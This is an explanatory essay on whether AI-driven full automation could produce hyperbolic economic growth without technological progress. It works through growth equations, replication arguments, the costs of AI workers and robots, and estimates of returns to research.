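# Can hyperbolic growth persist without efficiency gains?

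## Exponential, hyperbolic and explosive growth, and what counts as an efficiency gain

Economists usually state economic growth as the yearly percentage increase in what an economy produces. World output, the total goods and services produced in a year, now grows by about 3% annually. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Over longer stretches of history, the growth rate has risen. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, writes that growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

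Artificial intelligence might cause the percentage growth rate to start rising again. An economy can use its output to build more machines, but not more people. If AI systems and robots could do everything that people do, the economy could also build workers, whose output could be invested in still more workers. This loop might lead to a high, constant growth rate, or the rate might keep rising. The question is whether machines that build machines are enough for a rising rate, or whether technology also has to keep improving.

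### Doubling times

Doubling times are the simplest way to distinguish fast growth from accelerating growth. Suppose three economies each take two years to double their output for the first time.

A quantity that keeps doubling every two years is growing exponentially. Its percentage growth rate is constant, so every doubling takes the same time.

Growth is hyperbolic if, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. The whole infinite series of doublings then fits within four years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used this series in 1985 as a toy model of AI progress, as Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In this model, once AI supplies the labour that doubles the speed of computers, each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers, so they finish the next one in half the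 time.

In the last economy, the nth doubling takes 2/n years, so the first four take two years, one year, eight months and six months. These times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to converge. Growth therefore accelerates forever, but output is finite at every date.

| | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Accelerating, no end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four doublings (years) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 |
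| Time to 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 20 years | just under 4 years | 5.9 years |
| Time to 100 doublings | 200 years | just under 4 years | 10.4 years |
| Time to 1,000 doublings | 2,000 years | just under 4 years | 15.0 years |

Both right-hand columns show super-exponential growth, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. They are identical for the first two doublings, so an observer three years in could not tell which economy she was in.

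### The equations, and the date they give

Write Y for output and t for time. Exponential growth is the solution of

dY/dt = kY

The left side is the yearly increase in output. Dividing it by Y gives the growth rate, which is the constant k however large the economy is. At k = 0.03, output doubles about every 23 years.

Hyperbolic growth needs one change, a slightly larger power of Y:

dY/dt = kY^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero

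Now the growth rate is kY^ε, which rises as the economy gets bigger. The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. If ε = 1, doubling the size of the economy doubles its growth rate, but if ε = 0.1, it raises the growth rate by only 7%, for example from 3% to 3.2%.

To find how long this equation takes to reach infinity, add up the time it spends on each small step. A step of size dY takes dY/(kY^(1+ε)) years. Summing all the steps from the starting level Y₀ upwards gives a finite total, because the later steps go by so quickly:

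time to the singularity = 1/(ε × kY₀^ε) = 1/(ε × initial growth rate)

The singularity is the finite date at which the model goes to infinity. An economy that initially grows at 3% a year reaches it after 33 years if ε = 1, and after 333 years if ε = 0.1. Solomonoff's series is the case ε = 1 with a starting rate of 25% a year, which gives his figure of four years. With ε = 0, growth is exponential and the sum of the steps grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

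The formula applies from any starting point, so when the growth rate reaches g, the time left is 1/(εg). With ε = 1, growth takes 30 of the 33 years to climb from 3% to 30%, while output rises tenfold. With ε = 0.1, the same climb takes 300 years and output must rise ten-billionfold. So growth with a weak feedback is mathematically hyperbolic but hard to distinguish from exponential growth over any period that people are likely to observe.

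Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through an example for AI software in which the growing quantity is software quality, not economic output. They take ε = 0.39 and an initial growth rate of 15.4% a month, which would double quality every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. The equation reaches its singularity after 16.65 months. Because the growth rate rises during the first doubling, that doubling takes only 3.94 months; the general formula for its length is (1 − 2^(−ε))/(ε × initial growth rate). If 4.5 months is instead the actual length of the first doubling, the singularity comes after 19 months. The ambiguity in "doubling time" therefore changes the result by more than two months. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

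By that date, some factor the equation leaves out must have begun to limit growth. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects anything to become infinite. A hyperbola can describe growth well for a while and then fail, just as an exponential can describe the early spread of a population very well and then fail as the population runs out of room. In a well-known example from 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. The singularity of their curve falls on Friday 13 November 2026, but the real population stopped following the curve in about the 1970s.

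### Explosive growth is a matter of speed

Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. That is about ten times the present rate, and output would double every 2.6 years. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightens the definition by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year, which excludes rebounds. If a disaster halved world output and it then grew by 40% in a year, that year would not count because output would still be below its earlier level.

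The threshold depends on the speed of growth, not the shape of the curve. If the world economy grew at a constant 40% a year, output would multiply by 29 in ten years. That growth would be explosive, but it would also be purely exponential, with no singularity at any date. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3% a year to about 40%, the rate at which he assumed computing capacity improves. They also consider a burst of automation that briefly pushes growth above the threshold.

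If growth rises from 0.1% to 0.2% a year over five centuries while output doubles, it exactly fits the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1. The rise would be too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice. If nothing stops it, hyperbolic growth eventually passes 30% a year.

Not all authors use "explosive" this way. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models the accumulation of data and of machines as feeding each other, uses it to describe output that becomes unbounded in finite time (a singularity). A claim that AI makes growth "explosive" may therefore be about the speed of growth or about a singularity, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

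### Where the equations come from

Growth models derive equations like these from an account of how an economy makes things. At the centre is a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. With the numbers that Erdil and Besiroglu use, one common version reads

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L is labour, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is productivity, the output that the economy gets from a given bundle of inputs. Economists also call A "total factor productivity" or, loosely, technology.

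If L and K both double, Y doubles. The usual reason for expecting this is that a second set of identical factories and workers should produce as much as the first. If only K doubles, Y rises by just 23%. Davidson explains this by imagining a fixed workforce that receives more and more machines. Eventually all the workers are fully occupied, and another machine adds very little. This is why investment in machines cannot by itself sustain growth in the standard models.

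In these models, an input is accumulable if the economy can increase it by investing output. Capital is accumulable. Labour once was too, in a sense, because more food meant more people. But from about 1880 richer societies began to have fewer children, and Davidson treats that change as the reason growth stopped accelerating. Investment can hardly increase some other inputs, such as land.

Full automation means that AI and robots can do every task that people do, in production and in research. Labour can then be accumulated again, because part of each year's output can go into more AI workers and part into more equipment for them. L and K rise together, so a shortage of workers no longer holds back investment. With unchanging technology, output grows in proportion to the inputs and investment grows in proportion to output, so growth is exponential, at a rate that depends mainly on the cost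 of an AI worker. If even one indispensable task still needs a person, labour of that kind remains fixed.

### What counts as an efficiency gain

All the growth in the last example came from having more of every input. A stayed constant, so there was no efficiency gain in the main sense of the term, which is a rise in productivity. If a car plant reorganises its assembly line and makes 10% more cars with the same machines, workers and electricity, its productivity has risen. If it installs a second line instead, it makes more cars without becoming more productive. Output per worker is a poor measure of productivity because it rises whenever workers get more machines, even if technology hasn't improved.

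AI efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing yields. If engineers halve the computation needed to run a model of the same ability, the same data centre can host twice as many AI workers. Ord writes AI labour as computing power times efficiency. The literature on AI progress tends to use the letter A for this efficiency or for software quality, so an equation for A may describe a single industry rather than the whole economy. A rise in AI efficiency makes the whole economy more productive if chips are counted as the input, because the same chips now do more AI work. The size of the gain depends on the other inputs. Doubling the number of AI workers does not double car production if the steel, robots and power supply stay the same.

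Resource efficiency is the output an economy gets per unit of energy, land or material. Replacing solar panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity with ones that turn 30% yields 50% more electricity from the same field. But if the new panels cost four times as much to make, each unit of electricity may take more inputs overall, in which case productivity in the economist's sense has fallen. Resource efficiency matters most once an economy has begun to use up the energy or land within its reach. Before then, the economy can grow by using more of them.

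### The question in two equations

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the central argument in a short online comment. He considers a civilisation that is surrounded by energy it could use but does not yet use, and whose technology never changes. A civilisation twice as large can build new factories, power plants and workers twice as fast. The speed at which it grows is proportional to its size, f′ = f in his notation, so its growth is exponential.

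Suppose the expansion also improves technology, because a larger civilisation does more research or learns more from doing more. Each unit of its industry then builds faster than before. If productivity rises as the power α of size, growth becomes f′ = f^(1+α), which is the hyperbolic equation above with α in place of ε. The size of α depends on how quickly the returns to technology diminish. Even a very small positive α puts the exponent above one, because physical expansion already gives an exponent of exactly one. *Data-Driven Automation* contains the same result for an economy, where output becomes unbounded in finite time if productivity rises as any positive power of output.

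The argument depends on physical returns to scale being exactly one. If doubling every machine and every AI worker gives somewhat less than double the output, technology has to make up the shortfall before growth can accelerate. This requires r + d > 1, where r is the returns to research and d is the physical returns to scale.

Christiano also described a way to reach much the same equation without any physical growth of the civilisation. Better technology alone then has to drive further improvements in technology, which requires much stronger returns. He thought that earlier technologies had shown such returns, if a doubling of food counts as a doubling of output, and that modern information technology shows them too. His confidence in hyperbolic growth came partly from the historical acceleration, and he acknowledged a dispute over whether the record supports this particular curve or only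 some kind of dramatic acceleration.

The claim that any technological progress is enough for hyperbolic growth needs a qualification, because the progress has to continue and keep pace with some power of the civilisation's size. If productivity rose only with the logarithm of size, growth would accelerate without reaching a singularity. If productivity approached a ceiling, the growth exponent would fall back to one, and the civilisation would return to exponential growth, at whatever higher rate its better technology allowed, for as long as the free energy lasted.

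## Growth from copying machines when technology stands still

Suppose AI systems and robots do all the work, and technology never improves again. The economy can still grow by building more of the machines it already knows how to build. Write K for the value of the whole stock, including robots, factories, power plants and the computers that run AI workers. If each dollar of this stock yields a dollars of output a year, then

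Y = aK

The economy saves a fraction s of its output and turns it into new machines, while a fraction δ (delta) of the old ones wears out each year. The stock grows by saK − δK a year, and dividing by K gives

growth rate = s × a − δ

K has dropped out, so the economy grows exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on its size. If a is 0.5, the saving rate is 40% and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 15% a year, whether its machines are worth a trillion dollars or a thousand trillion.

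In today's economy, a falls as machines pile up around a limited number of workers. By the figures Erdil and Besiroglu use, the United States produced $20 trillion of output with about $70 trillion of capital in 2019, so a was 0.29. Doubling the capital without adding workers would cut a to 0.18, and further investment would keep lowering it until saving only replaced worn-out capital. Under full automation, a can stay constant. In their survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek interpret this constant as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

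### The replication argument

The result assumes that a stays constant however large the economy becomes (d = 1). Economists usually defend this assumption with the replication argument that an exact copy of all the economy's factories and workers should produce as much as the original. In the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu applies the argument to an AI company, which could double the number of tokens (fragments of text) it produces each day by doubling its processors.

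AI workers fit the argument better than people do. A firm that opens a second plant needs a second manager, who may be worse than the first, whereas a copy of an AI system is exactly as able as the original.

An economy with twice the inputs can produce at least twice the output, because it can run two copies of the old economy and may find a better use for the inputs. This holds only if every input doubles at the same quality. A second farm needs a second field, and if the remaining land is poorer, the second farm will yield less than the first. Scarce land and energy can push d below one in this way.

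### What a digital worker costs

Whether this exponential growth would also be fast depends largely on the price of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it with the production function Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L now counts AI workers and K covers only the other equipment. They choose A so that 180 million workers with $70 trillion of capital produce $20 trillion a year, as in the United States in 2019, and then hold it fixed. Each AI worker costs c dollars to build. Growth is fastest if the economy puts 70% of its investment into AI workers and 30% into equipment, and ignoring depreciation it comes to

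growth rate ≈ 1262 × s × c^(−0.7)

The number 1262 combines A with the effect of the 70/30 split. Because of the exponent, halving the cost of an AI worker raises the growth rate by 62%.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate c from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 computing operations per second. They price that much computing at $15,000. In their model, each AI worker then has about $6,400 of other equipment and produces about $32,000 a year. The worker and equipment together cost $21,400, so a dollar of investment yields about $1.50 of output a year, five times what a dollar of capital yielded in the United States in 2019. At a saving rate of 20%, the economy grows by 30% a year.

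Carlsmith's higher estimate of the brain's computation, which is ten times as large, raises the cost c to $150,000 and cuts growth to 6%. The cost also rises tenfold if AI software needs ten times as much computing as a brain to do the same work.

| What the cost covers | Cost per AI worker | Growth at 20% saving | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, at Erdil and Besiroglu's price | $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
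| Computing, recalculated from their chip and energy costs | $37,500 | 16% | 38% |
| Computing at $15,000, plus a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 7% | 83% |
| Computing, at the higher brain estimate | $150,000 | 6% | 100% |

*All growth rates are before depreciation.*

The second row is there because the $15,000 does not follow from Erdil and Besiroglu's inputs. They assume that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of energy over three years and delivers 1.6 × 10^15 useful operations per second, which works out at $37,500 per brain-equivalent. Even without their generous allowance for energy, the figure is nearly $19,000 and growth is 26%.

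Those are 2023 prices, and computing has been getting cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving of its price every 2.5 years. *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) for the institute Forethought, puts the halving time at about two years. Extrapolating either trend for three years would bring $37,500 down to between $13,000 and $16,000, so the original $15,000 may be roughly right for 2026. Cheaper computing is also an efficiency gain, so a model with fixed technology can start from the 2026 price but must then hold it constant.

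Depreciation matters more than any of these corrections. Erdil and Besiroglu leave it out of their main calculation, although a chip that lasts three years loses about a third of its value annually. If other equipment loses 5% a year, the average loss across the 70/30 mix is about 25%, which cuts growth from 30% to 5%. They also consider depreciation of 30%, and note that a saving rate of about 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, would then restore explosive growth. With the same depreciation but 20% saving, the economy would not grow, because all its investment would go on replacing worn-out machines.

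The calculation includes only the cost of computing, but many jobs require physical work. Besiroglu mentions estimates that about 30% of roles in the US economy could be done remotely. Davidson and Hadshar put the current cost of a humanoid robot at $30,000 to $150,000. Adding $100,000 to the cost of every AI worker reduces growth to 7%, as in the table. In one of their estimates, Davidson and Hadshar suppose that each robot works day and night and does the physical work of six people. In that case, the robot would add only $17,000 per worker and growth would be 18%.

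A rush to buy computing hardware could also drive up its price, according to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's work. Trammell and Korinek estimate that all the Nvidia processors in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if software matched the brain's efficiency, less than 6% of the 180 million workers in the model. The stock has doubled about every ten months for six years, and at that pace it could support 180 million in three and a half years. But a much larger human economy has paid for that growth, while a self-copying economy would have to buy its chips with what AI workers produce.

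### How quickly a robot economy could double

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long robots and their factories would take to double in number with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour to direct them.

In 2022, US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect the gains from running factories around the clock to outweigh the cost of the labour that factories also use, and they think AI could shorten the time by a factor of two to four by directing the work better. They estimate that the capital could reproduce itself in a year or less.

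The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot doing the work of six would earn $240,000 a year and pay back $100,000 in five months. A robot's present price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, but rapid doubling would require new factories. Building those in weeks instead of a year or two would be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the human planning and design that robot makers now pay for. They put less weight on this method, and their appendix ends with a looser range, "on the order of a few years".

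Damon Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder infers from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* describes the method, which works out how fast physical capital could reproduce itself if production were concentrated in the industries that matter most for growth. It uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry needs from the others, so the estimate covers mines and power plants as well as robot factories.

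*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* reports maximum growth rates from the first part's more detailed tables, which cover 398 sectors. The maximum is 0.56 a year, a doubling every 15 months, when capital takes over the work of human labour at an estimated cost. If all the equipment runs 24 hours a day, the maximum is 0.79, a doubling in under 11 months. If labour is free and equipment is used as it is today, the maximum is 0.61.

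So free labour raises Binder's maximum by less than a tenth, from 0.56 to 0.61. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, however, growth rises without limit as the cost of an AI worker approaches zero, because their production function lets cheap workers replace machinery. It gives each AI worker $6,400 of equipment, compared with about $390,000 for an American worker in 2019, yet the AI worker still produces almost 30% as much. This may be plausible for a law office but hardly for a steelworks. If industries need roughly the equipment they have now, factories, mines and power plants will be the main limit on growth once AI labour is very cheap.

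Both annual-doubling estimates assume that nearly all output goes into new capital, but people would presumably want to consume some of it. Suppose an economy loses 5% of its capital annually and would grow by 56% a year if it reinvested everything. In the simple model Y = aK, it would grow by only about 7% a year if it reinvested a fifth of its output, and it would have to reinvest 57% to grow by 30% a year. A yearly doubling is therefore better read as an upper limit on growth for a society, or an industrial enclave within one, that puts growth ahead of almost everything else.

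Actual robot production cannot settle the question, because people still build and pay for the robots. The world's stock of factory robots took six years to double most recently. Production of newer types is growing faster. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were made in 2025 and that output doubles every six months. The supply of high-precision reducers, gear units that robots need in their joints, currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. At the recent pace, production would reach that limit in two and a half years, although Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise it.

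### Speeding up with existing technology

Even with fixed technology, the growth rate can rise for a while. The simplest cause is a higher saving rate. If an economy that produces $1.50 of output a year per dollar of capital raises its saving from 20% to 40% of output, its growth before depreciation rises from 30% to 60%. Automation might encourage this by moving income from wage earners to owners of capital, who tend to save more. Trammell and Korinek also discuss models in which saving could fall because retired people, who are keener to spend, hold most of the capital. An economy cannot save more than all its output, so its growth rate has a ceiling.

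The switch from human to automated labour has a similar effect and could last for decades. Suppose people produce 99% of an economy's output and robots produce the other 1%. Human output stays constant, while robot output grows at a constant 30% a year. At first the whole economy grows by 0.3% a year. After about 15 years robots produce half of all output and growth has reached 15%. After another 15 years growth is just under 30%, where it stays. The economy's growth rate has risen nearly a hundredfold in three decades, even though robot technology has not improved and robot output has grown at the same rate throughout.

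An economy can also make better use of existing techniques. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* examines ways to raise Binder's maximum rate. Average plants could catch up with the best ones, and factories could do without facilities that exist only for human workers. Firms could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, or use more labour and less machinery. The paper even models each industry using the cheapest production method from any US input-output table since 1947. Catching up with the best plants is an efficiency gain, but it can't accelerate growth any further once every plant uses the best known method.

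### Economies of scale

An economy could keep accelerating on fixed technology if larger size made it more productive, so that d stayed above one. Let X be the whole stock of machines and AI workers, and let output be proportional to X^d. Leaving depreciation aside, X grows each year in proportion to output, so its percentage growth rate is proportional to Y/X. If d is greater than one, Y/X rises as the economy expands. Replacing X with Y^(1/d) gives the equation that Erdil and Besiroglu derive:

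dY/dt ∝ Y^(2 − 1/d)

When d = 1, the exponent is one and growth is exponential. When d = 1.1, the exponent is about 1.09, which makes growth hyperbolic with ε = 0.09. An economy that starts at 30% growth a year then reaches a singularity after 37 years, without any invention. The acceleration is slow at first, and output has to grow about two-thousandfold before the growth rate doubles. When d = 0.9, the growth rate halves by the time output has grown about five-hundredfold. In that case, depreciation would eventually stop growth.

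Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that estimates for the US economy show returns to scale that are "roughly constant" or slightly worse. He and Erdil cite a 1997 study of US production by Basu and Fernald and a 2022 paper by Kariel and Savagar as evidence that returns are well above 0.68. The 0.68 level matters for acceleration through research, but acceleration through scale alone requires d to exceed one, and none of this evidence suggests that it does for the economy as a whole. Estimates from present-day economies also can't show what would happen if output grew a thousandfold. Erdil and Besiroglu question how much such estimates reveal about an economy held back by other inputs.

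Individual processes often do have economies of scale. Doubling the width and height of a storage tank multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so it holds twice as much per square metre of steel, provided the walls can stay the same thickness. At some size the walls must be thicker, and it is then cheaper to build a second tank, which brings d back to one. Similarly, the cost of training an AI system is spread over all its copies. If training costs $10 billion and each copy needs $15,000 of hardware, a million copies cost $25,000 each and a hundred million cost $15,100 each. Beyond that, more copies hardly reduce the average.

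Whether such savings count as efficiency gains depends on what one compares. The steel in the small tank holds no more than before, and A in the production function has not changed, so there has been no gain in the strict sense of more output from the same inputs. But output per unit of input has risen across the economy, and a statistician who assumed constant returns would record a rise in productivity. An economy with d permanently above one would therefore grow hyperbolically without better technology, though its machines would still become more productive on average.

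The distinction is harder to draw when a larger economy uses more specialised machines. The benefit comes from scale if the designs already exist and the market was too small for them, but from better technology if someone has to invent them. Learning from production counts as better technology, because a factory that has learned to make cheaper robots can keep making them even if its output shrinks. Davidson and Hadshar expect these lower costs to double the growth rate of robots after the stock has doubled between one and five times. Without such improvements, they expect the rate to stay constant.

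### Automating production, research or both

Trammell and Korinek find that output grows exponentially if AI automates production but not research and technology stands still. They find that this growth is rapid unless machines are slow to reproduce or people save almost nothing.

If technology also improves at a steady rate, perhaps because human researchers keep working, growth accelerates. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. The growth rate rises exponentially. With technology improving 2% a year, it would rise from 30% to 60% in 35 years. This growth is super-exponential but has no singularity, because technology improves at the same pace however large the economy gets.

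Automating research alone has less certain effects. Production still depends on human labour, so output cannot grow simply by adding machines. Better technology produces more capital, which can pay for more automated research. But at the returns to research usually estimated for the US economy, this loop is too weak to sustain even exponential growth with a constant population. With a growing population, it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one third of population growth to one half. Research could still speed up greatly for a while as investment in it rose, and might reveal how to automate production.

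When AI automates both and resources are unlimited, growth is hyperbolic for any positive returns to research, which agrees with Christiano's argument.

### More copies of the same goods

Some economists may object that copying makes an economy larger without making its people much richer. If the world's population doubled and technology did not change, output might double too, but income per person would stay the same. The host of Hear This Idea calls this growing "out" rather than "up". Doubling the number of AI workers adds no people to share the goods, so each person has to find a use for twice as much. A household may want a second car but probably not a tenth. If buyers value extra goods less and less, measured output may grow much more slowly than the number of machines.

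Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the rich already live far better than the average person with existing technology. They argue that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude and, if resources were plentiful, require no invention. AI workers could provide much of what the wealthy buy, such as larger houses, private tuition and household staff, but not goods whose value depends on other people not having them, such as a house on a particular beach or membership of an exclusive club.

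The reply shows that existing technology leaves a lot of room for growth, but the room is finite. If people could make good use of a hundred times today's average consumption, growth at 30% a year would reach that level in less than 18 years. Someone who owns no capital would also gain little from the growth if machines are perfect substitutes for people, because wages stagnate when technology stands still. In the models that Trammell and Korinek survey, labour's share of income falls towards zero once machines can fully replace workers.

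Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept the objection, since they think explosive growth would be significantly harder to achieve if AI could not meaningfully speed up research. An economy that only copies what it already has cannot supply new products, which give people something else to want when they have enough of the old ones.

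## How better technology turns exponential growth into hyperbolic growth

When an economy can copy its machines and AI workers, its growth rate depends on how much each dollar's worth of them produces. Better technology raises that amount. If engineers redesign a robot so that it takes half as much steel, electricity and machine time to build, the same factories can make robots twice as fast. One such improvement raises the growth rate to a new constant level, so the rate keeps rising only if technology keeps improving.

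The case for hyperbolic growth is that a growing economy produces these improvements itself. A bigger economy can fund more AI researchers, computers and laboratories. Their research raises productivity, so the same machines produce more output. Under full automation, output can buy every input, including researchers, so the extra output funds still more research. Davidson describes this loop as running from ideas to output to AI systems and back to ideas.

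Any of these steps could fail. Higher output funds more research only if society keeps spending a similar share of its income on research. Research raises productivity only while there are useful things left to discover, and new methods raise output only once firms adopt them. In today's economy, the loop breaks because a country can't use its extra output to manufacture more scientists.

The loop is strong because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. Economists call ideas "nonrival" for this reason, and Erdil and Besiroglu trace the acceleration in growth models to this property. Every additional robot costs money to build, but a better robot design costs the same to invent whether one factory uses it or a thousand do. If doubling all the machines doubles output, then doubling the machines and also improving their design more than doubles it.

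### The law of idea production

The argument needs two equations. The first is the production function of an economy that can build all its own inputs:

Y = A × K^d

K stands for everything physical that the economy uses, AI workers included, and d is the physical returns to scale. The second equation, the law of idea production, describes how productivity grows:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ × A^(−φ) × I^λ

The left side is the percentage growth rate of productivity. Research effort, I, is measured by the number of researchers or the money spent on them, and θ (theta) is a constant.

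The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress at a given moment. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers improve technology twice as fast. But some researchers will probably duplicate each other's work, which makes λ smaller. If λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If φ is 3.1, roughly the figure for the US economy, the same research effort yields percentage gains that are about a quarter smaller once productivity has risen by 10%, and almost 90% smaller once it has doubled.

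If research effort grows at a steady rate, productivity eventually does too, at the rate where the extra effort just makes up for the extra difficulty:

φ × growth of A = λ × growth of I

growth of A = r × growth of I, where r = λ/φ

So r, the returns to research, combines both problems in one number. With r = 0.32, research effort has to grow by 3.1% a year to keep productivity growing by 1% a year. If a country permanently doubles its research effort, its productivity will eventually be about 25% higher than it would otherwise have been.

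Models with a positive φ belong to semi-endogenous growth theory. They are "endogenous" because technology comes from research inside the model, but only "semi" because, in a human economy, the long-run growth rate still depends on population growth, which comes from outside the model. If the number of researchers stopped growing, productivity would continue to rise, but by a smaller percentage each year. Since population growth is slowing, Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible this century if AI doesn't replace human researchers. In the same theory, growth accelerates when the economy can build its researchers.

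*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the theory to AI research. It treats gains in AI efficiency as population growth for AI labour, because they let the same computers run more researchers. Without such gains, a fixed stock of computers can run only a fixed number of automated researchers, which cannot sustain exponential progress. An economy that builds more computers can add researchers by copying them, even if efficiency does not improve, but it needs efficiency gains to raise the rate at which it can copy.

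### Why the condition is r + d > 1

Suppose an automated economy's stock of machines and research budget have both been growing by 10% a year. With r = 0.32, productivity grows by 3.2% a year. If d = 1, the additional machines contribute another 10%, so output grows by about 13.2%. That output funds next year's machines and research, so both will grow by more than 10%, which makes output grow faster again.

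Now suppose d is only 0.6. The additional machines contribute 6% and research 3.2%, so output grows by 9.2%. Investment and research budgets can no longer grow by 10%, so growth slows.

For growth to continue at a constant rate g, the contributions of research and of physical expansion have to add up to exactly g:

g = r × g + d × g

If r + d is greater than one, the right side is larger than the left at every positive growth rate, so the growth rate rises over time. If r + d is less than one, the growth rate falls towards zero, although output can keep rising. Growth is exponential only if r + d is exactly one.

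If d = 1, growth is exponential when technology does not change (r = 0), as in an economy that only copies, but any lasting r above zero makes it hyperbolic. A small r delays the model's singularity but does not remove it. If d is below one, research has to make up the difference before growth can become hyperbolic.

Diminishing returns make each discovery harder than the last, but they would rule out hyperbolic growth only if research had to sustain the loop by itself. With a fixed stock of machines, better technology would have to generate enough extra output to support the next improvement, which requires r to exceed one. The economy-wide estimate of r is about a third, though it may be higher for AI software. But an economy that can copy all its inputs already gets a contribution of one from physical expansion.

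The condition assumes the economy has a single kind of technology. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several research sectors, where discoveries in one sector help research in the others.

### How large the returns to research are

The usual estimate of r comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the percentage growth of technology divided by the number of researchers. This ratio would be constant if ideas were not getting harder to find and twice as many researchers made technology improve twice as fast.

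In their 2017 working paper of the same title, Bloom and colleagues measure progress in the United States as a whole by growth in total factor productivity, the A of the production function. They measure research effort by dividing national spending on research and on other intellectual products, such as software and films, by the average earnings of college-educated men. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired, so higher salaries alone don't count as more research.

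Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort measured in this way rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. The country had to double its research effort that often to keep technology growing at the same rate.

These figures also give φ if we assume λ = 1. Research productivity is then proportional to A^(−φ), so it falls by φ% for every 1% that technology advances. It fell by about 5% a year while technology advanced by about 1.5% a year, so φ is a little over 3. The working paper's estimate is 3.4, which makes r 0.29. Erdil and Besiroglu take r ≈ 0.32 from the published version, or φ ≈ 3.1. With that r, the threshold for hyperbolic growth is d ≈ 0.68, well below the constant returns that the replication argument implies.

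The assumption about λ has little effect on r. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort, whatever λ is. Here that ratio would be 1.5/4.3, or 0.35.

How one counts researchers matters more. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, average graduate earnings have risen by less than the cost of an equally able researcher, and the estimated 23-fold rise in research effort is too large. In the online appendix to the paper (2019), Bloom and colleagues repeat the calculation with two faster-rising measures of wages and get φ = 2.5 and φ = 2.6, which would make r about 0.4.

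The estimate of r could also be too high, because productivity can rise without research, for example when workers move from badly run firms to better ones. If half of the measured growth had such causes, r would be only about 0.16, and growth would be hyperbolic only if d were above 0.84. With d = 1, growth would be hyperbolic under any of these estimates.

The estimates for single industries vary far more. According to Bloom and colleagues, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density also grew by 35% a year over that period, so the difficulty rose slowly relative to the progress made. The working paper's estimate of φ for chips is 0.2, so r would be 5. For corn yields, its estimates of φ are between 4.5 and 7.2, depending on which research is included, so r would be between 0.14 and 0.22. The economy-wide r of about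 0.3 could therefore change if research moved from some industries to others.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in individual firms fell by about 9% a year on average. They looked at firms because the aggregate figures could be misleading if the economy keeps adding new products, with the same number of researchers working on each. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* reports a fall of 5.2% a year in German firms, close to the US aggregate.

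Some critics dispute what such numbers mean, and the OECD describes one objection based on American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant while yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year. The critics say that if the same effort keeps producing the same number of extra bushels, ideas are not getting harder to find. In the law of idea production, a constant absolute gain from constant effort is the case φ = 1, because the same number of bushels is a shrinking percentage of a growing yield. With λ = 1, r equals one. The disagreement is partly about what "harder" means, but if the critics' description of corn held for the whole economy, r would be about three times the usual estimate and growth would accelerate more strongly.

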